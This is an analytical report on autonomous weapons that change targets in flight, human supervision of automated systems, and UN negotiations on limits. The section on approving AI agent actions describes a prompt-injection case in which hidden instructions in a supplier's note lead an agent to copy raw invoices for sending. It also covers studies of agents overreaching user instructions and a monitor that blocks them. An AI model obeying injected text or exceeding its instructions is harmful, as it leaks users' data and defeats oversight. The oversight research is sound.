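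The public accounts of the tests also come from the people who ran them. Steven Stockbridge, the programme's principal investigator, was "very pleased" with the first test, even though neither bomb hit a target it had selected. The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* called the test "not a complete success". To its credit, the Air Force Research Laboratory disclosed the software fault itself, but published far less about the test conditions than an independent evaluator would need.

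The Air Force had planned a harder test for 2022, in which the bombs would fly alongside a networked version of an air-launched decoy in a complex scenario, but it scrapped the test, according to Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions*. It moved the work into the Colosseum, a simulation environment that pairs real weapons with virtual copies. Defense Daily's *EpiSci ‘Best in Class’ in Golden Horde Colosseum, DIU Says* dates the move to September 2021 and describes the testing there as competitive. Engineers can run far more trials in a simulation than in the air, but the simulation includes only what someone has modelled.

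After the first flight, the Air Force said it did not intend to add the technology to the Small Diameter Bomb but wanted to use it in other weapons. The War Zone mentions a long-range cruise missile as a candidate and suggests that crews could eventually launch such weapons into a general area without having identified a specific target. That would go well beyond the original idea of bombs that are allowed to switch between known targets. Much the same software could also search for unknown targets, so planners could make the change simply by loading broader target groups.

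### Changing or losing control in flight

Crews could order missiles to change target in flight long before Golden Horde. The US Navy has had one such missile, the Block IV Tomahawk, since 2004. It flies at roughly 880 km/h, so when it is 300 km from its target, the crew has about 20 minutes to redirect it, provided the communications link works. This estimate doesn't show how many missiles one person can redirect in that time.

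Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links so heavily that engineers have designed drones to complete the last part of an attack without one. The operator marks an object on the video feed, and software then tracks it and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts off the video and the controls. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that many Ukrainian drones now have this "target lock", according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal (2026). One of them, the Hornet, is linked to its operator by satellite but can lose the signal in a steep dive.

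Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes what an operator's screen shows. The signal drops out several times, and the drone then waits for someone to confirm a target. After the drone locks on, the display changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone needs no further input. Trench Art reports that such guidance became common on small quadcopters in 2025 and spread to longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026. Russian developers announced serial production of a comparable drone, the Tyuvik, in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

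A target lock leaves the choice of target with the operator, who picks a particular object while looking at it. But the operator may lose the chance to abort. If a civilian walks up to the targeted vehicle ten seconds before impact and the link is down, nobody can call off the attack. The software might also lose the vehicle behind a tree and pick up a similar one on the other side, unintentionally changing the target.

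Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) describes a drone system that uses software to find targets. As Ukraine's defence ministry describes it, an operator flies the drone to a designated grid square, where the software takes over, recognises military equipment by its appearance, marks a valid target and steers the drone into it. If nobody approves the mark, people have set a target profile and an area, but the software chooses the vehicle, which is closer to the rule-based choice in Golden Horde than to a target lock. The ministry says the software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Russian forces have responded by painting vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse it.

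Accounts conflict on how far Ukraine has gone. Zhluktenko said the operator makes the final choice of target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard spoke of "task-level autonomy", meaning software handles jobs such as tracking and final guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's description or with target locks.

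The same article discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, that ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their links in mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. A developer may want to make a product sound impressive, so the claim is fairly weak evidence.

The evidence is better for the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, because investigators had its wreckage. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026) reports that analysis of the debris showed the drone had selected its own target. This is compatible with Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account if the operators specified propane tanks in general and the software chose one of them.

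American forces may soon have many more drones from companies with experience in Ukraine. Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, was one of the two highest scorers in the second phase of a Pentagon competition for cheap drones (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The size of the order does not show how many of these drones will be able to finish an attack on their own.

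### Orders in plain language

The Pentagon also wants software that plans tasks for groups of vehicles. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, listed seven priority projects in its January 2026 AI strategy. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management. Another, Swarm Forge, brings elite military units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting.

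In the first Swarm Forge experiment, on 8 January, one drone led three others that struck three simulated tanks within seconds. A narrator in the Pentagon's video said the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. The two accounts differ on whether the drone or the operator chose the targets, even though this was a staged demonstration with only three.

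Five days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which works with technology companies, launched a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch-screen orders into instructions for many vehicles at once. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wants people to give orders in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Part of the motive is a shortage of operators. Ukrainian units assign one person to each drone, but American commanders cannot spare that many, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026).

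Two sample orders from the contest guidance differ in how much they leave to the software. The first is to "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a standard formation that leaves little to interpret. The second is to hold position and await orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which leaves open what counts as a threat and what the vehicles should do about it. If the commander has defined both in advance, the order is a rule much like those in Golden Horde. If the software decides them, the system has moved towards goal-based retargeting, and Davidovic argues that this kind of interpretation passes authority to the machine.

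Some of the people involved have tried to separate translating orders from making decisions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people who said OpenAI's technology would only turn voice commands into digital instructions and would have no targeting authority. Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* reports that several people familiar with the contest, and even some defence officials, were uneasy about generative AI doing more than that. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, by contrast, were expected to work on the entire project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review.

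The line is reasonable for orders like the first, but gives little protection with the second. A program that translates "threat" into a list of things to attack has influenced the targeting, whether or not anyone gave it targeting authority. The contest is also due to move closer to actual attacks. Manson describes five phases that begin with software alone and later cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

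The orchestrator must also keep working when its connection comes and goes. The guidance asks companies to show operators realistically whether they can still reach the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is sensible, given that people aboard the Gettysburg believed their data link was working when it was down.

On 19 November 2026, the department announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results after the contest, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A high success rate on formation orders would be weak evidence of who decides. More useful measures would be how often the software interprets an order like the one about Line Bravo as the commander meant it, and whether the operator notices when it doesn't.

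## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

If one operator commands many vehicles at once, as the Pentagon hopes, the formal power to stop any of them may give the operator little control. A supervisor's veto is real authority only if the supervisor notices what the machine is about to do, can judge whether it is right, and has time to stop it. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, using simulated missiles, pictures of aircraft and AI agents that handle office work.

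### Consent and exception

Under management by consent (a person "in the loop"), the machine acts only if a person agrees, while under management by exception (a person "on the loop"), it acts unless the person objects in time. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan cite the Patriot missile system's semi-automatic mode as an example of the first and its automatic mode as an example of the second. They write that in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision.

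The two arrangements differ most when the supervisor does nothing. A distracted supervisor delays the attack under consent, because the machine waits for approval, and a target may escape. Under exception, the machine attacks unless the supervisor stops it, so the same distraction lets the attack go ahead.

Designers of AI agents use similar arrangements. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, its "watch mode" also requires the user to supervise actively, which is closer to management by exception.

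A small calculation, purely as an illustration, shows how both arrangements can break down. Suppose that a supervisor needs 20 seconds of attention to decide on a veto, and that requests arrive every 10 seconds. The largest share of requests that the supervisor can examine is:

10 / 20 = 0.5

If 360 requests arrive in an hour and each takes 20 seconds to examine, even a supervisor who never looks away can examine only 180, so at least half go unexamined. Under exception, where actions proceed unless vetoed, the other 180 go ahead. Under consent, where actions need approval, they wait, and since the backlog would take another hour to clear, the supervisor will be tempted to approve requests without reading them. Even if only one request arrives all day, a supervisor who needs 20 seconds to examine it cannot make proper use of a 15-second veto window.

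### How many missiles one person can redirect

The US Navy had to consider such limits when it developed a version of the Tomahawk missile that crews can redirect in flight. Earlier versions needed no supervision after launch. The Navy expected strikes with as many as 128 of the new missiles. Mary Cummings, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues tested 42 Navy personnel on a simulation of the operator's job.

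In the experiment Cummings (2004) describes in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, the operator used two screens. One had a map of the missiles and targets, with a bar for each missile's time of impact and remaining fuel. The other had a table of the missiles that could still change target, and a chat box. When an urgent target appeared, the operator had to redirect a missile to it, following rules of engagement and orders from superiors.

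Operators controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets arrived every two or four minutes. The researchers scored the speed and accuracy of the operators' decisions. They also sent questions through the chat box, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. They used reply time to measure workload, and the accuracy of the answers to measure how well the operators understood the situation.

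Cummings and colleagues report that operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12 at both arrival rates, and note that air traffic controllers reach a similar limit at about 16 aircraft. It is less clear whether operators' understanding also got worse. Cummings and colleagues write that it did at 16 missiles, but Cummings found no significant difference between workload levels in the chat answers and suspected that the questions were a poor measure.

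These results do not establish a general limit of 12 or 16 missiles per operator. The published averages are based on only 13 or 14 people each, and Cummings and colleagues call the findings "somewhat narrowly scoped". The operators mainly had to match missiles to targets that somebody else had chosen. They would probably have managed fewer missiles if they also had to check each target for civilians. Even at 12 missiles per person, a strike with 128 missiles would need 11 operators.

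The tests also suggested that performance falls once a person is busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. A supervisor therefore needs some slack. In the veto example, two supervisors could just about examine every request if neither ever paused. To keep each of them below 70 per cent, an employer would need:

20 / (10 × 0.7) ≈ 2.9

That means three supervisors for a stream of requests that one person might appear to be handling.

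Many operators also answered every chat message before they dealt with an urgent target, even though the researchers had told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and the chat box last. Cummings classed operators as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after the alert, and these operators tended to have lower overall scores. The correlation was only about −0.29, and Cummings had not planned this analysis in advance, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason to doubt any estimate of capacity that assumes supervisors will always look first at what matters most.

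### Following wrong advice

Software can reduce a supervisor's workload by recommending what to do, but the supervisor then has to recognise bad recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, ran an experiment while they were designing the Tomahawk display. They gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training and then two retargeting problems on paper. One problem came with the computer's ranking of the possible missiles. Half the students also had intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top recommendation wrong.

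The students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Those given a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those given a correct one (p = 0.024). They also took no longer to decide, although the intelligence they had been given should have made them hesitate.

Each student made only one decision, on paper, which is weak evidence about naval officers, and Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test did not prove that the wrong advice caused the errors. They still changed the design so that the computer would work out which missiles could reach a new target, a tedious job with clear rules, but would not recommend one. This kept the final choice with the operator but made the process somewhat slower.

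*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on how people's knowledge of AI affects their use of its advice. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft. They had either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

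In most rounds, participants then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that extensive knowledge makes them more discerning. People who got every practice round of the task right changed their answer about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent of the time for those who got none right.

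The main weakness of these figures is that they combine switches to a right answer with switches to a wrong one, and only the second kind is a mistake. A person who switches 25 per cent of the time may be making good use of good advice. The sample also included very few real experts, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. A separate analysis gives somewhat better support for the value of experience. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were better at telling when to follow it, and their accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

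Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

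The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets were volunteers from a selective academy and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common. The cadets did pay more attention to whether the source of the advice had been tested, which is roughly what good training should achieve.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Some participants may have distrusted the AI, and others may just have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew, under extreme stress, rejected the ship's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down in 1988.

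In both experiments, people had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado could not do this, because the symbol for a missile was already on the screen. The experiments may therefore understate how readily people accept a machine's classification when it is the first thing they see.

### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent's request for approval can look harmless even when the action it would complete is harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

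They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 23 seconds |
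| Those details, the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2 per cent | 85.8 per cent | 33 seconds |

With the ordinary prompt, reviewers approved more than half of the unsafe requests, so their approval gave little protection. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Organising the information around the consequence may have helped further, but this is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

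Better review also took about twice as long. At 33 seconds per decision, a person who received a request every 10 seconds could examine only about 30 per cent of them. An employer who improves the display without reducing the number of requests may get better decisions on a smaller share of them.

People might avoid some of this work by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways to supervise an AI agent. The 113 participants had no software background and supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another relied on an AI model to review them. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

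The people who set rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. Of the 245 overreaching actions that the 35 rule-setters faced, 148 went through. A person had approved 133 of those, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved more overreach than people who had set no rules. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions, but the three designs differed in several ways, so Yan cannot isolate the cause. Some participants may also have approved an extra action because they thought it was useful. If so, the agent exceeded its instructions, but the person exercised real authority by allowing it.

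Careful supervisors can miss problems too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents doing coding work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a defect that caused no obvious error. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied considerably. Even a sincere and diligent supervisor's assurance that the work has been checked is therefore weak evidence that it is sound.

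### Fear, rank and rare events

Most work on AI oversight is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Dangerous requests can be far more common in such studies than they usually are at work. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were unsafe, and participants knew their job was to judge them.

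Suppose instead that one request in 100 is unsafe, and that a reviewer performs as well as people did with the best display. Over 100 requests, the reviewer would on average refuse:

1 × 0.758 ≈ 0.8 unsafe requests

99 × 0.142 ≈ 14 legitimate requests

Only about one refusal in 20 would be correct. A reviewer who kept refusing safe requests would probably start to refuse less often, and so miss more of the rare dangerous ones. This is an illustration, since the study did not test a mix in which dangerous requests were rare.

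Laboratory sessions are also short. Hossain and colleagues' sessions took about 20 minutes and the cadets' survey typically took 12, while a missile crew or an office worker may have to stay alert for a whole shift. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, have identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking users to approve each action. People get used to the prompts and begin to approve them without scrutiny.

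No participant had to overrule a senior officer or explain a missed target afterwards. In a real unit, a junior operator may have the formal power to veto an attack but good reason to fear using it. Training can also discourage dissent, as it did for the Patriot crews, who learned to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues warn that an armed force could order its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Any resulting errors would come from the organisation's decision, and a test of individual bias would not detect them.

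A wrong answer in these experiments could not get anyone killed, either. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course mark. Real danger might make people hurry and accept whatever the screen shows. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research finding that people grow more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise, and the crew of the Vincennes rejected correct information under stress. Supervisors in combat might therefore do better or worse than those in the laboratory, and they may well make different mistakes.

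### When supervision helps

People can do better when supervising an agent than when working alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this with manipulative web pages, such as those designed to steer users into choices they did not intend. Each participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw the agent Operator on eight others. The researchers played back the agent's actions and counted letting the playback continue as approval, much as in management by exception. Overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

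The other experiments suggest that a veto is more useful when the supervisor can see the original restriction and the earlier steps that bear on the request, and has enough time to read them. It probably also helps if the supervisor knows how thoroughly the machine has been tested and has practised the task without it, since people who did well in practice relied less on its advice. None of this helps much if the supervisor has too many requests to examine.

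Software can reduce the number of requests for human approval by blocking some actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from and compares each proposed action with the user's restrictions. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When it was allowed to block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, and the agent completed only slightly less of its legitimate work. With such a monitor, the person's most important decision may be how to write the restrictions at the start, because the software then decides which actions they cover.

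## What states have agreed about changes during a mission

Rules loaded in advance limit a machine only if it cannot change them once it is running. By December 2025, diplomats at the UN had drafted a clause against such changes for an agreement on autonomous weapons, but they seem to have dropped it from the report they adopted in September 2026.

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) held 30 days of formal meetings to agree on elements of a possible "instrument", which could be a binding treaty or a voluntary code. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft known as the rolling text.

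### The draft of December 2025

The definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if an operator has set the target's parameters. For example, if a planner loads a profile for a type of tank and the weapon searches for one, the weapon is autonomous under this definition. McFarland might say that the planner has already made the decision, but the negotiators could agree on which weapons the rules should cover without settling that dispute.

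The draft also lists measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control. Three of them affect what a weapon may do once it is on its way:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a guarantee that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time
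- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself, or both

The first measure covers all four parts of a weapon's scope. The second protects the first, since a limit on area has little effect if the weapon can extend the area by itself. The draft does not define "mission parameters", but the term most naturally refers to the settings people load before launch.

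### What delegates changed

The chair's office circulated a draft report on 7 July 2026 and a revised one on 3 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The group adopted the final version a day later. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays an account, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the last 15 hours.

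The chair's draft of June 2026 had kept most of the December measures, but many of the safeguards were missing from the published report, according to a comparison by the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21 (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026).

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Functionally integrated" weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target | Weapons and components "operating together" that are capable of doing so, with loss of life |
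| Targets set by a person | Setting parameters does not exempt a weapon | The same, but choosing a specific group of targets does exempt it |
| Types of target, duration and area | Limits on all three | Probably kept in some form |
| Number of engagements | A limit | Removed |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Removed, according to 한겨레21 |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | A ban on use | Removed |
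| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |

The three limits marked as probably kept are not on the magazine's list of deletions. The group had also agreed on something similar in its 2023 report, which called on states to limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The December wording of the mission-parameter clause was not adopted intact, but what happened to the clause is less certain than the table suggests. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate was still explaining how Turkey understood "paragraph 36D" on mission parameters on the afternoon of 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted the report. Delegates may have deleted the paragraph that evening, or they may have kept a reworded version that the magazine did not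 count.

The new definition is broader in one respect. Paragraph 25 covers systems "capable of" choosing and attacking targets, and In den Bosch explained that a system's purpose or primary function makes no difference. So a drone whose operator normally picks the target would count if it can also search for one by itself. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "operating together" is also looser than "functionally integrated". In a network of sensors and weapons, a different sensor may spot the target in each attack, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon.

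The exemption for a "specific group of targets" could have undone much of this. In den Bosch therefore put on record that the phrase means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the weapon picks does not qualify. In another United Nations transcript, a delegate agrees with the ICRC that "group of specific targets" would be better. A convoy is a specific group even if nobody has looked at each vehicle in it, and a bus that joins after launch might seem to belong to the group. The alternative wording would require somebody to have picked out every vehicle.

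Delegates disagreed about the deletion of the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable estimate from the information available before an attack, and does not require users to foresee the weapon's effects. The United States called the ban redundant. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the text without objection.

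The group also removed a requirement that weapons be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Turkey had said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. States also disagreed about the order of the words "control" and "judgement". Portugal and Pakistan wanted "human" to come first, so that nobody could read "control" as something a machine might do alone.

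Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text, but still considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It credits the report with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

### Three changes during one mission

States could still bring back the December clause, so it is worth testing on a hypothetical mission. A commander wants to keep enemy radars from tracking transport aircraft that will fly over that evening. A planner programs an armed drone with the profile of one type of mobile radar, a search area of 400 square km and a four-hour time limit. An operator then launches the drone, which has no radio link.

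**A new target that fits the profile.** The radar that analysts had found is gone, but the drone detects another of the same type 6 km away and destroys it. No setting has changed, so the clause does not apply. Golden Horde's bombs did much the same when they attacked a "pop-up" target in February 2021. If the drone had more weapons, it could go on to attack a third radar and a fourth. Only a limit on the number of engagements would stop it, and delegates removed that limit.

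The drone finds no radar, but it detects a truck carrying the generator that powers one and adds generator trucks to its target list. The type of target is surely a mission parameter, and this change is hard to call insignificant. The December clause would therefore require a person to step in. Without a radio link nobody can, so engineers would have to design the drone not to attack the truck.

**A new reading of the goal.** Suppose the planner had instead told the drone to attack "equipment that supports the radar network". The drone works out that a telephone mast carries the radars' data, and attacks the mast. The area, the time limit and the wording of the order are unchanged. Lawyers could argue that the drone modified nothing, or that it replaced what the planner meant with something else. To settle this, investigators would need a record of how the drone interpreted the order, and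 the requirement for traceability might have given them one.

The clause therefore works much better against a machine that edits a list than against one that interprets a goal, which is the kind that worries Davidovic.

"Significantly" leaves room even in simpler cases. Suppose that the drone attacks only vehicles that score at least 80 out of 100 as a match for the radar. After seeing several radars under camouflage nets, it lowers the threshold to 75. If the area holds 300 civilian trucks, of which one in 1,000 scores at least 80 and one in 100 scores at least 75, the expected number of trucks that it might attack rises from

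300 × 0.001 = 0.3

to

300 × 0.01 = 3

An engineer could fairly call a five-point change a minor adjustment, even though it puts ten times as many trucks at risk. The December draft does not specify whether to measure a change by its size or by its consequences.

Small changes can also add up. If the drone enlarges its search area by 5 per cent 15 times, the area grows to:

400 × 1.05^15 ≈ 832 square km

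No single step looks significant, but the drone ends up searching more than twice the area anyone approved. States could prevent this scope creep within a single flight by comparing every change with the settings at launch instead of with the previous setting.

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at an online consultation in January 2026 were concerned about the word "significantly" and the reference to machine learning. Others wanted users to receive new training whenever an AI system is modified. "Significantly" has a purpose, because a ban on every change could stop a drone from flying around a storm. A clearer rule might let the drone change its route freely but never its target types, area, time limit or number of attacks.

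Turkey's delegate understood paragraph 36D to let a weapon act autonomously, for example to navigate or protect itself, as long as a person had approved the mission parameters in advance. Turkey rejected any reading that would require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Turkey's view and the December clause lead to the same answer in the first of the three cases. A user can also decide such things deliberately. With the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, for example, users set the policy on secondary targets. But prior authorisation protects people only if it is narrow. Someone who authorises attacks on "military vehicles" across a whole province for a day has also set mission parameters, and a weapon could do great harm without changing them. The exception for self-protection matters too, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was acting under a self-defence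 rule.

### Who checks the new target

Nobody has looked at the second radar before the drone attacks it. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether this kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object about to be hit is of that kind. For example, an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still confirm that the object the sensor has detected is a rocket launcher.

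People can finish all four tasks before launch if a person picks the target in advance, but if the weapon picks it, the last task has to wait until the weapon has found something. Sari concludes that the operator cannot complete the duty at activation and that the machine must do part of the checking.

The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate legal judgements to machines. As Sari describes its position, users must satisfy themselves when they activate a weapon that every strike it might make will be lawful. Sari objects that users have no particular object to judge at that point, and that a strict version of this view would make all autonomous weapons illegal, which the ICRC does not claim.

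Sari is right that nobody can inspect a radar before finding it, but the ICRC's proposed limits would make the lack of that check less dangerous. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is far less likely than a civilian bus to change status during a mission. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but not in the afternoon. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a weapon may fail to recognise that someone is wounded or surrendering.

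Sari would instead let a machine check targets only if its operator can anticipate how it will do so and account for the result afterwards. Sari based this on the draft's requirements for predictability and traceability, which delegates removed ten days after the article appeared.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. Autonomous weapons can select targets themselves, while semi-autonomous weapons are designed to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review.

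The American phrase is close to the one in paragraph 25 but comes without In den Bosch's explanation. If American officials accepted "all radar vans in this valley" as a specific target group, they could call a weapon semi-autonomous when the UN group would call it autonomous.

The directive also requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time frame and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must break off or seek further operator input before continuing, and the drone without a radio link can only break off.

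This is stricter than the December clause in one way, because the standard is what people intended, whether or not they loaded it as a setting. A commander who never meant to attack telephone masts could say that the drone failed the standard in the third case. But the drone can compare its plans only with the intentions that somebody put into its software. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking other countries, because it is an internal policy. The update the president ordered in June 2026 may already have changed some of these requirements.

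### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Jurist, the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

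Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria had said that states needed legal clarity because a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. It also doubted that another round of talks without a clear aim would resolve anything, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

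Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own form. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States preferred voluntary norms. It had earlier voted against a UN resolution on military AI because it feared a step towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

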